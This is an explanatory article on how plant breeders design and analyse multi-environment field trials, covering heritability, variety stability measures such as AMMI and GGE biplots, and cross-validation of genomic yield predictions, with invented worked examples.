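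Falling back from species to family is a milder form of abstention. The drone images give some field evidence for it, since the broad labels were often right where the species labels were wrong. In that test, though, Picon and colleagues scored each level for the whole image set, so the model did not choose the level itself. They leave a confidence threshold for making that choice to future work, and they say that the system, which BASF already uses to assess its trials, can't yet reliably flag uncertain predictions for human review.

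A sprayer has to spray or pass each plant before anyone can check the image, so when its model is uncertain, it can only follow a default. A phone app can send the photograph to an agronomist. To find out whether the app's flagging works in a new region, the agronomist also has to check a random sample of the answers it did not flag. In the invented example, the app did not flag 150 wrong diagnoses, and someone who looked only at flagged images would never see them.

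## How do breeders separate a variety's merit from the luck of place and year?

A variety can win a field trial by luck, because its plots had better soil or the weather suited it. Growing each variety in several randomly placed plots corrects for the soil, but only trials at other sites and in other years can correct for the weather. Breeders have a formula for how much each extra plot, site or year improves the result.

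### From planting to harvest

The Bangladesh Rice Research Institute has run multi-environment trials since 2001, at nine stations in the winter season and eight in the monsoon. According to *50 years of rice breeding in Bangladesh* (Rahman, Malik and colleagues, 2023), each station divides its trial into three blocks, and each block contains one plot of every variety, in random order. A wetter block therefore affects every variety, and the comparison stays fair. The random order prevents any variety from always getting the best corner. Three plots of each variety also show how much yields vary by chance within a field.

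Workers transplant seedlings of the same age by hand and replace any damaged ones within a week. At harvest they leave out the border rows, where plants grow under different conditions. They then adjust the grain weight to a moisture content of 14%, so that damp grain doesn't inflate a variety's yield.

Randomization doesn't remove every bias. BioSS, a Scottish statistics institute, reports that tall varieties in winter barley trials reduce the yields of shorter neighbours by shading them. The shortest variety has taller neighbours wherever it is placed in the trial, so it would yield less there than in a farmer's field, where all the plants are equally short.

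The Bangladeshi trials keep nearly all their old varieties, but most programs replace theirs quickly. In the US public soybean trials from 1989 to 2019, breeders grew only 0.47% of the possible combinations of variety, site and year (Krause, Dias and colleagues, 2022, *Using large soybean historical data to study genotype by environment variation*). To compare varieties grown in different trials, breeders include a few control varieties, called checks, in every trial. Suppose variety A yields 8.0 tonnes per hectare in 2021 and variety B yields 9.0 in 2022. If the check yields 7.5 in the first year and 8.8 in the second, A beat it by 0.5 and B by only 0.2, so A is probably the better variety.

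Breeders grow several checks partly because a check can have a lucky year too. The soybean trials have about three, and breeders seldom keep one for more than four years. *Breeding progress, environmental variation and correlation of winter wheat yield and quality* (Laidig, Piepho and colleagues, 2016) reports that German wheat trials have at least three checks, which stay for about 7.5 years on average. Checks take up a lot of space, accounting for 13,010 of the 77,802 wheat yields, or one in six, in *Effects of systematic data reduction on trend estimation from German registration trials*.

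### Barley in Minnesota

Ronald Fisher, a statistician at the Rothamsted research station in England, developed randomized field designs in the 1920s. He also developed the analysis of variance, which divides the total variation in results among its sources. Yates (1935) notes in *Complex Experiments* that randomized blocks began in agricultural field trials and proved useful in almost every branch of science.

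A barley trial in Minnesota was an early application of these methods to several places and years. According to Wright's *Yield data from a Minnesota barley trial*, it compared ten varieties at six stations in 1931 and 1932, with three randomized blocks at each station and different land each year, for a total of 360 plots of a fortieth of an acre (about 100 square metres) each. Immer, Hayes and Powers (1934), in *Statistical determination of barley varietal adaptation*, found that varieties responded differently to stations, years and particular combinations of the two, by more than plot error could explain. Some varieties were still significantly better overall. But two years provide only one comparison between years, so the trial gave little information about how much varieties' responses usually differ from year to year.

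The data later became famous because of one station, Morris, where every variety's yield changed between the two years in the opposite direction from yields at the other five stations. The statistician William Cleveland suggested in 1993 that someone had probably swapped the years by mistake. Wright disputed this using additional records in *Revisiting Immer's Barley Data* (2013). In the longer series, which covers ten years and 18 varieties, local drought, insects and disease affected yields more than any statewide difference between years, so the result at Morris was not surprising (R-bloggers, 2014).

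Even a real swap would have done little harm to the varieties' overall ranking, since each variety's average includes both years at Morris. Missing results are a more serious problem. *Multi-environment trial of barley in Minnesota at 6 sites in 1927-1936* notes that Morris has no yields for 1933 and 1934 because the crop failed in a drought. An average over the remaining trials leaves out the conditions in which drought tolerance would have mattered most.

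In *The analysis of groups of experiments*, Yates and Cochran (1938) set out general methods for combining trials from several places and years. They warned that the analysis used for a single experiment may need changes, because plot error can be larger in some trials than in others.

### The model

Breeders now describe the yield of a plot as a sum:

yield = mean + environment + variety + variety×location + variety×year + variety×location×year + plot error

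In symbols, for variety i at location j in year k, and plot m of that variety:

yᵢⱼₖₘ = μ + Eⱼₖ + Gᵢ + GLᵢⱼ + GYᵢₖ + GLYᵢⱼₖ + eᵢⱼₖₘ

The variety effect, G, is what breeders want to know: how far a variety's yield is above or below the average of all varieties, over all the places and years in which farmers might grow it. The next three terms divide genotype-by-environment interaction into parts:

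- GL is an advantage that a variety has at one location every year, perhaps because it tolerates the acid soil there.
- GY is an advantage at all locations in one year. A rust-resistant variety might have one in a year when rust is widespread.
- GLY is an advantage at one location in one year. For example, a variety might flower just after a late frost that damages the others.

The environment effect, E, includes everything that raises or lowers all varieties equally. It can be very large, but it cancels out when a breeder compares varieties grown in the same trials. The unusual yields at Morris were mostly due to E.

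Each of the other effects has a variance, which measures how widely its values are spread. Breeders call these variance components and usually write them with the same letters as the effects, so G also stands for the variance of the true differences among varieties.

### Why breeders treat environments as a sample

Farmers will grow the chosen variety in other fields and later years, so breeders treat the trial environments as a sample from the target population of environments, meaning all the places and seasons in which farmers might grow it. In *Optimal allocation of trials to sub-regions in crop variety testing*, Prus, Filová and colleagues (2026) therefore model every effect that involves a location or a year as random, so that an advantage a variety had only at the trial sites counts as luck.

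A breeder who cared only about the trial fields would count a variety's advantage in those fields as merit. Vision researchers make a similar choice when they decide whether to test a model on new images from the fields it was trained on or on images from other fields.

However, trial sites are rarely a random sample. Research stations are located for practical reasons, and the Bangladeshi trials all use favourable land. In Germany, farm wheat yields were about 2.5 tonnes per hectare below trial yields. This gap wouldn't affect the choice of variety if all varieties lost the same amount on farms, but some may depend more than others on the careful management at trial sites. More plots or years at the same stations can't correct this kind of bias.

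### What an extra plot, site or year is worth

A variety's average over a series of trials contains its true merit and some leftover luck. The average of n independent effects has a variance n times smaller than that of a single effect. With l locations, y years and r plots per trial, the average includes l location effects, y year effects, l × y effects for particular locations in particular years, and l × y × r plot errors. The variance of the leftover luck is therefore:

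error variance = GL/l + GY/y + GLY/(ly) + e/(lyr)

Heritability of the mean is the share of the variance among variety averages that comes from true differences:

heritability = G / (G + error variance)

It depends on the trial design as well as the plants, so a breeder can raise it by testing the same varieties more thoroughly.

Suppose the variances are 0.30 for G, 0.10 for GL, 0.10 for GY, 0.40 for GLY and 0.60 for e, in (t/ha)². The table compares six ways to use 24 plots per variety.

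| Sites | Years | Plots per trial | GL/l | GY/y | GLY/(ly) | e/(lyr) | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.025 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 0.017 | 0.100 | 0.067 | 0.025 | 0.59 |
| 24 | 1 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.100 | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.017 | 0.050 | 0.033 | 0.025 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 2 | 1 | 0.008 | 0.050 | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.78 |

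Plot error contributes the same amount in every row because the number of plots never changes. The designs differ only in how well they average out the interactions. With all 24 plots in one field, plot error is already so small that an unlimited number of plots there would raise heritability only from 0.32 to 0.33. Adding sites helps much more, but sites in the same year can't average out GY. An unlimited number of sites in one year would give a heritability of 0.75, the same as 12 sites over two years with one plot per site each year.

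The single-field trial would still look convincing, because 97% of the variance among its averages would count as merit if the breeder included all the interactions. The trial shows very reliably which variety was best in that field that year, but that is a poor guide to which one farmers should plant.

Breeders can also use heritability to estimate how much of a winning margin is real. If a variety finishes 1.0 tonne per hectare above the average, its expected true advantage is that margin multiplied by the heritability, or 0.32 tonnes after the single-field trial and 0.71 after two years at six sites. BioSS is working on this kind of adjustment for British trials, to improve predictions of future performance. If effects are normally distributed, the single-field trial would rank the better of two randomly chosen varieties higher 69% of the time, and the two-year trial 82%, compared with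 50% by chance.

By this arithmetic, one plot per trial is always best if the total number of plots is fixed and new environments cost nothing extra. *A Systematic Narration of Some Key Concepts and Procedures in Plant Breeding* notes that studies of plot allocation inevitably reach this conclusion, but that it applies only when a breeder can add sites or years. Many programs have a fixed set of stations and need to know how many plots to grow at each. In *Estimation of the Optimal Number of Replicates in Crop Variety Trials*, Yan (2021) found that one or two plots per site would have been enough for Canadian oat trials from 2015 to 2019. A second plot also lets a breeder distinguish plot error from GLY, which is impossible with only one.

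Years are harder to add than sites because breeders have to wait for each season. They often compromise by testing in stages. New soybean lines usually spend a year at nine or more sites with two plots each, and the best lines move on to 15 sites with three or four plots each. This lets breeders discard weak lines using fewer plots, but they may also discard a good line that had an unlucky first year.

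### When sites and years are not separate

The formula assumes that a trial returns to the same locations each year. Prus and colleagues point out that this is never quite true for annual crops, because farmers and stations rotate their fields. Some statisticians therefore treat every trial as a new location, which moves GL into the GLY term:

error variance = GY/y + (GL + GLY)/(ly) + e/(lyr)

For the six-site, two-year trial, this raises heritability only slightly, from 0.71 to 0.72. For a breeder who used one station for 12 years, with two plots a year, it would raise heritability from 0.64 to 0.80. The higher figure is justified only if a variety's advantage disappears when the trial moves to the next field. If the advantage comes from the station's climate, it will return every year, and the breeder will mistake local adaptation for general merit.

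Nearby sites can also share weather. Prus and colleagues divide the target population into sub-regions and add an interaction between variety, sub-region and year. Adding sites within a sub-region can't average out that interaction, just as adding sites within one year can't average out the variety-by-year interaction (GY). They use their method to choose how many trials to place in each sub-region, and can give more weight to sub-regions with more farmland. They also use results from one sub-region to improve predictions for another, to the extent that varieties perform similarly in both. Breeders decide separately whether to choose different varieties for different sub-regions, based on how large and consistent the interactions are.

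### Variance components in real trials

The Bangladeshi series is long enough to estimate all of these components, which are in squared tonnes per hectare. Rahman and colleagues analyzed about 20 years of yields from 41 winter and 45 monsoon varieties.

| Source of variation | Winter rice | Monsoon rice |
|---|---|---|
| Environment (E) | 0.929 | 0.642 |
| Variety (G) | 0.115 | 0.262 |
| Variety × location (GL) | 0.042 | 0.046 |
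| Variety × year (GY) | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Variety × location × year (GLY) | 0.254 | 0.270 |
| Error of a three-plot mean (e/3) | 0.092 | 0.070 |

Environment accounts for 64% of the total variance in winter and 49% in the monsoon season. Among the effects that don't cancel out, GLY is the largest in both seasons, and in winter it is more than twice G. Rahman and colleagues conclude from the small GL and GY components that the varieties rank consistently across trials. That is reasonable for averages over many trials, but the large GLY component means that rankings often differ between single trials.

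Putting these components into the formula gives the heritability of smaller trials:

| Trial, with three plots per station | Winter rice | Monsoon rice |
|---|---|---|
| One station, one year | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| All stations, one year | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| All stations, three years | 0.83 | 0.91 |

An unlimited number of plots at one station in one year would raise the winter figure only from 0.22 to 0.27. Extra years are valuable even though GY is the smallest component in the table. A breeder working in a single winter would need about 71 stations to match 27 trials spread over three years at nine stations.

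GY is as small for monsoon rice, which relies on rain, as it is for irrigated winter rice, so irrigation probably doesn't explain the low value for winter rice, even though it makes a crop less dependent on the year's rain. Soybeans in the United States also have a larger variance for GL than for GY. For such crops, the first few extra sites help more than the illustrative example suggests.

For the whole series, Rahman and colleagues report heritabilities of 0.866 in winter and 0.915 in the monsoon season. The formula would give about 0.94 and 0.97 for varieties grown at every station for 20 years. The reported values are probably lower because many of the varieties are recent and had been in the trials for only a few years.

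In German wheat trials, Laidig and colleagues similarly attribute 76% of the variance in yield to environment and 9% to variety, which leaves about 15% for interactions and plot error. Excluding the variance due to environment, a single trial with two or three plots would have a heritability of about 9/24, or 0.38.

The rice and wheat analyses probably underestimate how much untested candidates differ, because they include only varieties that had already passed selection. They also remove the steady improvement from older to newer varieties before estimating G. A breeder comparing unselected lines would probably find a larger G, and so a higher heritability from the same trial.

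The formula also uses one average value for plot error, although some trials are much noisier than others, as Yates and Cochran warned. *A Bayesian Updating Framework for Long-term Multi-Environment Trial Data in Plant Breeding* (2026) finds marked differences in plot error between environments in the same Bangladeshi rice data. Rahman and colleagues allowed for these differences by analyzing each trial separately, then combining the variety averages with more weight on the precise ones. With equal weights, a waterlogged field with patchy plants would influence the ranking as much as a uniform one.

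## How do breeders tell a stable variety from one suited to particular places?

The heritability formula treats every interaction between variety and environment as random noise. This suits a breeder who wants one variety to recommend across a region, but not a farmer whose land is dry every year. Breeders therefore also study these interactions to learn which varieties they can recommend everywhere and which they should recommend only for particular places.

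### Two meanings of "stable"

*Revisiting superiority and stability metrics of cultivar performances using genomic data* (2024) distinguishes static from dynamic stability. A variety with static stability yields about the same everywhere, while the yield of one with dynamic stability rises and falls with the environment as much as the average variety's does. In a good year, a variety with static stability doesn't produce the extra grain that others do.

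Studies use conflicting labels for the types of stability. *Selection of Stable Cultivars Using a Safety-First Rule* (Eskridge, 1990) uses "Type 1" for static stability and "Type 2" for dynamic stability, while *Finlay–Wilkinson random regression for yield and yield stability prediction in cereals* (Sandro, Blancon and colleagues, 2026) uses "type I" for dynamic stability. A reader comparing studies has to check the formulas to see which type each one measures.

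### How a variety responds to better conditions

Finlay and Wilkinson (1963), in *The analysis of adaptation in a plant-breeding programme*, grew 277 barley varieties for several seasons at three sites in South Australia. To measure how good each environment was, they used the average yield of all the varieties there. Subtracting the overall average gives an environmental index, which is negative in poor environments and positive in good ones. They then fitted a straight line for each variety:

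yield = variety's mean + slope × environmental index

Here is an invented trial of two varieties, in tonnes per hectare:

| | Slope | Index −2 | Index 0 | Index +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety A | 1.3 | 3.4 | 6.0 | 8.6 |
| Variety B | 0.7 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 7.2 |

When the index rises by one tonne, A gains 1.3 tonnes and B gains 0.7. The lines cross at an index of −1/3, where 6.0 + 1.3 × index = 5.8 + 0.7 × index. B is the better choice in environments below that point, and A is better above it.

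A slope of 0 means static stability, and a slope of 1 means dynamic stability. B, with a slope of 0.7, is therefore more stable than A, with a slope of 1.3, in the static sense, but they are equally unstable in the dynamic sense.

A slope can also hide erratic yields. Suppose a third variety yields 4.5, 5.0 and 8.5 in the same environments. Its slope is exactly 1, but the line predicts 4.0, 6.0 and 8.0, so the variety falls a full tonne short in the middle environment, perhaps because of a disease there. Eberhart and Russell (1966), in *Stability Parameters for Comparing Varieties*, added a term for these departures from the line:

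Yᵢⱼ = μᵢ + βᵢIⱼ + δᵢⱼ

Here μᵢ is the mean of variety i, βᵢ is its slope, Iⱼ is the index of environment j and δᵢⱼ is the departure. Breeders who follow this method look for a high mean, a slope near 1 and small departures. But a large departure may have a cause that breeders could identify, such as acid soil, so it doesn't necessarily mean the variety is unpredictable.

A more basic objection is that the index comes from the same yields it is supposed to explain. The slopes of all the varieties in a trial must average 1, so each slope depends on which other varieties the breeder included. If a breeder adds a variety yielding 5.0, 5.6 and 6.2 to the invented trial, the average variety becomes less responsive, so B's slope rises from 0.70 to 0.91 and A's from 1.30 to 1.70, although neither variety's yields have changed. B now looks almost perfectly stable in the dynamic sense. Eskridge therefore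 advises extreme care in applying such results to varieties outside the trial.

Estimating slopes also takes many environments. Sandro and colleagues recalculated the slopes of four oat varieties, which breeders had grown in more than 200 environments each, using random samples of 2 to 200 environments. The estimates changed little once a sample had more than about 20 environments. Earlier estimates of the number needed range from about 20 to 200, depending on the crop and trait.

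Sandro and colleagues also report that 15 environments are enough for barley and wheat, but the evidence for this is weaker. The wheat data cover only 16 environments, and the largest sample they tried had 10. They also judged each sample by how closely its slopes matched those from the full data, which include the sample, so large samples were bound to match fairly well.

The choice of environments matters more than their number. If yields scatter equally around the line, two environments with indices of −2 and +2 estimate the slope twice as precisely as eight environments at ±0.5. In the barley and wheat data, the most informative locations tended to be those with unusually high or low yields. But a line always fits two points perfectly, so a breeder with only two environments could not measure the deviations from the line that interested Eberhart and Russell.

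### Weighing yield against risk

A breeder still has to decide how much yield to give up for stability. *Assessment of a method for cultivar selection based on regional trial data* (Lin and Binns, 1991) uses a measure from 1988 that avoids this decision by comparing each variety with the best one in every environment. A variety's score is the average of its squared shortfalls. The original formula also halves the result, which doesn't affect the ranking. A falls short only in the poor environment, by 1.0 tonne, and scores 0.17. B falls short by 0.2 and 1.4 tonnes and scores 0.33, so A does better on this measure. Squaring gives large shortfalls more weight, so nearly all of B's score comes from the 1.4-tonne shortfall in the good environment.

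That would be little comfort to a subsistence farmer, who can lose more from one failed harvest than several good ones bring in. Eskridge borrowed a rule from economics for investors who want above all to avoid bankruptcy:

safety-first index = mean yield − z × √V

V is a measure of instability, and z sets how cautious the breeder is. If yields are normally distributed and V is their variance across environments, a z of 1.645 gives the yield that a variety falls below one time in twenty. But V can also measure only the instability that comes from a slope other than 1, and this changes the result:

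| Measure | Variety A | Variety B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean yield | 6.0 | 5.8 | A |
| Standard deviation across environments | 2.6 | 1.4 | B |
| Distance of slope from 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | equal |
| Average squared shortfall, halved | 0.17 | 0.33 | A |
| Safety-first, V = variance across environments | 1.7 | 3.5 | B |
| Safety-first, V = effect of slope | 5.2 | 5.0 | A |

The same thing happened with real data when Eskridge applied four versions of the index to 12 maize varieties grown at 15 locations around the world. Pirsabak(1), an early-maturing variety, had the lowest mean yield and came last on three versions. On the version that uses variance across environments, it came fourth, because its yields varied so little.

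That fourth place depends on an unusually cautious choice of z. Studies of subsistence farmers put z between 0.5 and 1.5, and at 0.5 Pirsabak(1) would drop back into the bottom three. The variance is also uncertain, because with 15 environments the true value could easily be half or twice the estimate.

Worldwide trials also mix variation between places with variation between years. A farmer in Pakistan faces only the conditions there, so yield differences between countries are a poor guide to that farmer's chance of a bad harvest. Eskridge accepts that the variance across environments may mean little when the sites are so diverse. Lin and Binns add a measure of how much a variety's yield at one place varies between seasons, which is much closer to the risk a farmer takes.

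### AMMI, GGE and their dispute

A single slope can't describe a variety that tolerates drought but suffers from rust. Two newer methods let the data determine which differences between environments matter. Both start with a table of average yields, with a row for each variety and a column for each environment:

- AMMI (additive main effects and multiplicative interaction) subtracts the environment averages and the variety averages, which leaves only the interaction.
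- GGE (genotype plus genotype-by-environment interaction) subtracts only the environment averages, so the differences between variety averages stay in the table with the interaction.

For variety A in the invented trial, AMMI leaves values of −0.6, 0 and +0.6, while GGE leaves −0.5, +0.1 and +0.7. A breeder can see directly from the GGE values that A loses in the poor environment and wins in the other two. With AMMI, the breeder first has to add back A's average advantage of 0.1.

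Each method then approximates what is left as a sum of components, each of which is a score for the variety multiplied by a score for the environment. The first component captures as much of what is left as any single component can, and each later one captures less. Breeders usually keep one or two and discard the rest as noise. The number kept appears in the method's name, as in AMMI1 or GGE2.

With two components, a breeder can plot the varieties and environments as points on one graph, called a biplot. On a GGE biplot, lines divide the graph into sectors, and the variety at the outer corner of a sector is predicted to perform best in the environments in that sector. Breeders use these sectors to define mega-environments, which are groups of environments where the same variety performs best.

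Yan, Kang and colleagues (2007), in *GGE biplot vs. AMMI analysis of genotype-by-environment data*, prefer GGE, arguing that GGE2 explains more of the combined variation in variety averages and interactions than AMMI1. They also value its graph for judging test environments, which AMMI doesn't offer. Gauch, Piepho and Annicchiarico (2008), in *Statistical Analysis of Yield Trials by AMMI and GGE*, reply that AMMI2 captures more than GGE2 and so shows the winners more accurately in complex data. They find AMMI1 simpler to read when one component captures the interaction well.

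For a complete table, both claims about explained variation follow from the mathematics. The variety averages act like a component that has the same score in every environment, so AMMI1 amounts to a two-component model with one component restricted. GGE2 is the best possible fit with two components, so it explains at least as much variation as AMMI1. AMMI2 amounts to three components and explains at least as much as GGE2. But a model with more components also fits more of the noise, so neither comparison shows which method would better predict next year's winners.

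The two sides also disagree about how much effort to put into choosing the number of components. Gauch and colleagues say it is vital to find the model that predicts most accurately, while Yan and colleagues warn against overstating the gain. The choice matters for drawing zones. In a trial of 18 winter wheats at nine locations in Ontario, AMMI1 and GGE2 both give two mega-environments, while AMMI models with more components give three to six.

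Even the two zones may not be real. Yang, Crossa and colleagues (2009), in *Biplot Analysis of Genotype × Environment Interaction*, resampled the Ontario data 10,000 times to see how uncertain the scores were. The intervals for the two zones overlapped, as did those for the two varieties that appeared to win in them. However, these intervals may be too wide, because the sign of a component is arbitrary and a resample can reverse all its scores without changing the fit. One variety has a score of 1.45 and an interval from −1.72 to 1.76, which looks like the result of many such reversals.

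Results from repeated years give stronger reason for caution. Researchers analyzed Alberta's spring wheat trials separately for each year from 1981 to 2002, using GGE analysis. According to Yang and colleagues, the pattern of winning varieties did not repeat, so there was no basis for dividing the province into zones. A breeder who had looked at only one of those years could have drawn convincing zones that didn't hold the next year.

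### Factor-analytic models

AMMI and GGE need a complete table, but breeders drop weak varieties every year, which leaves most of the table empty. Both methods also treat every average in the table as equally reliable unless the analyst adjusts for differences in reliability. Factor-analytic mixed models avoid both problems by working from the individual plots. They treat variety effects as random, which shrinks the estimates for poorly tested varieties toward the average. They also estimate how closely variety performance correlates between each pair of environments.

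With 73 environments, estimating every variance and covariance separately would require 2,701 parameters. A factor-analytic model instead describes each environment by its scores on a few shared factors, plus a variance of its own:

variety's effect in an environment = sum of (environment's loading × variety's score) + effect specific to that environment

Using four factors in the model reduces the number of parameters to 359. The shared part resembles the components of AMMI and GGE, and Yang and colleagues describe close mathematical links between the methods. Unlike AMMI and GGE, the model keeps the specific part as a separate source of variation, though breeders usually leave that part out when they summarize a variety's performance.

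In *Plant Variety Selection Using Interaction Classes*, Smith, Norman and colleagues (2021) fitted a four-factor model to data on 622 Australian wheat varieties in 73 environments. The model explained 74% of the genetic variance. They then grouped environments whose loadings had the same signs on all four factors, which gave eight classes. Varieties ranked largely the same across environments within a class, with average correlations between 0.84 and 0.92. Between the two most different classes, the average correlation was about 0.35. The variety Trojan ranked first in one class and in the middle of another, while Ballista was near the top in both.

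Correlations within classes are high partly because the same loadings define the classes and determine the correlations. These correlations also leave out the specific effects, which account for the other 26% of the variance.

A farmer can use a class to choose a variety only if they know which class next season will fall into. The published loadings suggest that this is hard to predict. Of the ten locations with trials in all four years, none stayed in the same class, and five were in a different class every year. Some of these changes are slight, since a small shift can change the sign of a loading near zero. But the factor that causes the most reranking seems to depend heavily on the year. In 2016, 13 of the 15 environments had negative loadings on it, compared with 14 of the 58 in the other years. For these farms, a variety like Ballista is probably safer than one that excels in a single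 class.

*From family trials to genomic mate allocation* (2026) warns that a model with only one factor can miss crossover interactions and make varieties look more broadly adapted than they are. It also notes that the model does not identify what causes each factor. For example, Smith and colleagues found that their second factor partly separated early-maturing from late-maturing varieties, but maturity did not fully explain that factor.

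### One variety or several?

To choose between a broadly adapted variety and several local ones, breeders need to know how common each kind of environment is in the target population of environments.

Suppose half the target environments are poor, with an index of −2, and half are good, with an index of +2. Growing variety A everywhere averages 6.0 tonnes, and growing B everywhere averages 5.8. Growing B in the poor environments and A in the good ones averages (4.4 + 8.6)/2 = 6.5 tonnes, half a tonne more than growing A everywhere.

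Farmers can get that gain only if the poor environments are consistently the same places. If every farm has both good and poor years, farmers can't know at planting which variety to sow, and they lose the gain. Zones therefore make sense only when the variety-by-location interaction is large and the same varieties perform best in the same places year after year.

Zones also have drawbacks. A breeder who divides 12 trial sites between two zones has only six sites to inform each decision, and seed companies have to produce and sell more varieties. But varieties rank more consistently within a well-chosen zone, so each zone needs fewer trials. Sandro and colleagues cite an estimate that oat breeders need about 21 environments if they ignore zones, compared with four to six per zone if they account for them.

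Breeders cannot reliably identify the zones from geography. *Assessing the role of genotype by environment interaction of winter wheat cultivars* (2025) found in trials across North China from 2014 to 2018 that some distant locations with different farming conditions belonged in the same mega-environment. It recommends selecting varieties within these groups.

### When the trials miss the target

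In the invented example, A's average advantage over B is 0.2 + 0.6 × the average index. The average index over the trial sites is zero, so A yields 0.2 tonnes more there. If conditions on farms are one tonne worse than at the trial sites, B yields 0.4 tonnes more on farms, and a breeder relying on the trials would recommend the wrong variety. The gap between trials and farms can be larger than one tonne, as it was for the German wheat yields. But poor management may not affect varieties in the same way as poor soil, so the only reliable check is to grow some candidates on ordinary farms.

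A trial site can show clear differences between varieties and still be a poor guide to how they will perform across the region where they will be grown. *Multi-environment evaluation identifies high-yielding and stable winged bean* (2026) compares 30 lines of winged bean, a tropical legume, in six Nigerian environments. The 2022 trial at Ikenne showed the largest differences between lines, but its results were not close to the average across all six environments. In 2023, the same site was among the most representative of that average, so one season is not enough to decide whether to keep a site. The six-environment average may also be a poor match for Nigerian farms.

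Breeders sometimes want an unrepresentative site. A very dry station can show which varieties survive a rare drought, and extreme sites help to estimate slopes. But it is a mistake to give such a site the same weight in a variety's average as one that represents thousands of farms. Breeders can estimate the slopes from all the sites, then calculate each variety's expected yield under the mix of conditions found on farms.

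Climate change alters that mix while breeding is under way. If average conditions in the invented region became half a tonne worse, B would overtake A by 0.1 tonnes. This calculation assumes that future bad years will resemble past ones. But the index is an average yield, so it can't distinguish a hot year from a wet year with a lot of disease. Eskridge suggests replacing it with measurements such as temperature and rainfall. That would also remove the objection that the index comes from the same yields it is used to explain.

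Breeders may also have to reconsider which trials they throw out. They often discard data from anomalous environments because it makes predictions worse, but Sandro and colleagues point out that conditions that used to be unusual are becoming more common. Data from a trial that failed in a heatwave may be more useful for predicting how varieties will perform in 20 years than how they will perform on an average farm this year.

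*Prediction of Australian wheat genotype by environment interactions and mega-environments* (2025) advises breeders to plan for the climate several decades ahead, because changes in a breeding program take so long to reach farmers. It suggests giving more weight to the hotter environment classes, which it predicts most often for Australia's northern growing regions. Climate models consistently project a hotter Australia, but their rainfall projections are less consistent. Breeders there can therefore select for heat tolerance with some confidence, but they still need varieties for both wet and dry seasons.

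## How do breeders test predictions for varieties and environments not yet seen?

Field trials cover only past seasons and the varieties grown in them. Each year, a breeder may have thousands of new lines but room to test only some of them. Breeders can now use DNA to predict which lines are worth growing. They test those predictions in different ways, depending on whether the variety, the environment or both are new.

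### Predicting yield from DNA

Genomic prediction estimates a variety's performance from its DNA markers and from trials of its relatives. A marker is a position in the genome where varieties differ, and a laboratory can read tens of thousands of them from a leaf sample. Yield depends on many genes with small effects, so breeders use all the markers together, often to calculate how closely each pair of varieties is related.

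The standard method is GBLUP (genomic best linear unbiased prediction). With only one tested relative, it reduces to a simple product:

predicted advantage = relatedness × heritability × relative's measured advantage

If a relative yielded 1.0 tonne per hectare above average in a trial with a heritability of 0.6, and its relatedness to the new line is 0.5, the new line's predicted advantage is 1.0 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 tonnes per hectare. With many relatives, GBLUP weights their results jointly, so ten nearly identical sister lines don't count as ten independent pieces of evidence.

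### Four ways to hide results

To test a prediction method, breeders hide some of the trial results they already have, predict them from the rest and compare the two. Suppose a breeder has these invented yields and wants to test a prediction for variety C in environment 3:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety A | 8.1 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| Variety B | 7.6 | 6.6 | 7.0 |
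| Variety C | 8.4 | 6.5 | 7.9 |

There are four standard schemes, which differ in what else the breeder hides along with the 7.9:

| Scheme | What is new | Hidden results | Results left | Decision it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV2 | only the combination | C in environment 3 | 8 | filling gaps when each variety grows at only some sites |
| CV1 | the variety | the whole row for C | 6 | choosing among untested lines for environments with trial data |
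| CV0 | the environment | the whole column for environment 3 | 6 | choosing among tested varieties for next season or a new site |
| CV00 | both | that row and that column | 4 | choosing among untested lines for next season or a new site |

In real tests, breeders hide many results at once, often a fifth of them, and repeat this until they have predicted every result. *MegaLMM improves genomic predictions in new environments using environmental covariates* (Hu, Rincent and Runcie, 2024) recommends testing a model under all four schemes, because doing well in one doesn't guarantee doing well in another.

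In CV2, the model can use a variety's own results from other environments, while in CV1 it has only results from the variety's relatives. Because an environment includes its season, CV1 measures how well a model predicts new lines in a season when other lines have already been observed. A breeder who treats a CV1 score as the expected accuracy for next year will usually be too optimistic.

The four schemes correspond to the tests Kamangir and colleagues ran on cowpea. Their baseline resembles CV2, and their other tests had new genotypes (CV1), a new place or year (CV0), or both (CV00).

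The meanings of CV1 and CV2 vary between papers, so readers have to check each paper's definitions. *Towards a sweetpotato genomic-enabled breeding* credits the names to a 2012 paper by Burgueño and colleagues and uses them as above. *Multi-variant GWAS and genomic prediction dissect the genetic architecture*, on tomatoes, swaps their meanings. In *Phenomics-derived temporal maize health and environmental index enhance physiology-informed genomic prediction*, "CV1" means how closely the model fits its own training data, which does not test prediction.

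### Two kinds of correlation

Researchers usually report accuracy as the correlation, r, between predicted and measured yields. They can calculate it within each environment and average the results, or pool all the environments and calculate it once. In this invented example, the two disagree completely:

| | Good site: measured | Good site: predicted | Poor site: measured | Poor site: predicted |
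|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety A | 11.0 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Variety B | 12.0 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Variety C | 13.0 | 11.5 | 7.0 | 5.5 |

The pooled correlation is 0.92 because the model correctly predicts high yields at the good site and low yields at the poor one. Within each site the correlation is −1, so a breeder who followed the predictions would choose the worst variety at both.

Pooled correlations are especially misleading when environments differ much more than varieties do. *Structured multimodal deep learning improves genomic prediction in future environments* (Potze, van Eeuwijk and Athanasiadis, 2026) analyzed eight years of North American maize trials. Differences between environments accounted for 59.5% of the variance in yield, differences between hybrids for 5.2%, interactions between the two for 9.2%, and noise within trials for the rest. A model that predicted every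 environment's average perfectly, but gave all hybrids there the same yield, would have a pooled correlation of √0.595, or 0.77, even though it couldn't help a breeder choose a hybrid. A model that predicted every hybrid's average merit perfectly, but no differences between environments, would help with that choice, yet its pooled correlation would be only √0.052, or 0.23.

### How much accuracy new varieties and environments cost

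Acharya, Garcia‐Abadillo and colleagues (2026), in *Reaction norm modeling of high‐dimensional genomic and environmental data improves prediction accuracy*, applied all four schemes to about 3,200 winter wheat lines grown in 25 environments in North Carolina. The table gives the within-environment correlation for the best of their five models under each scheme.

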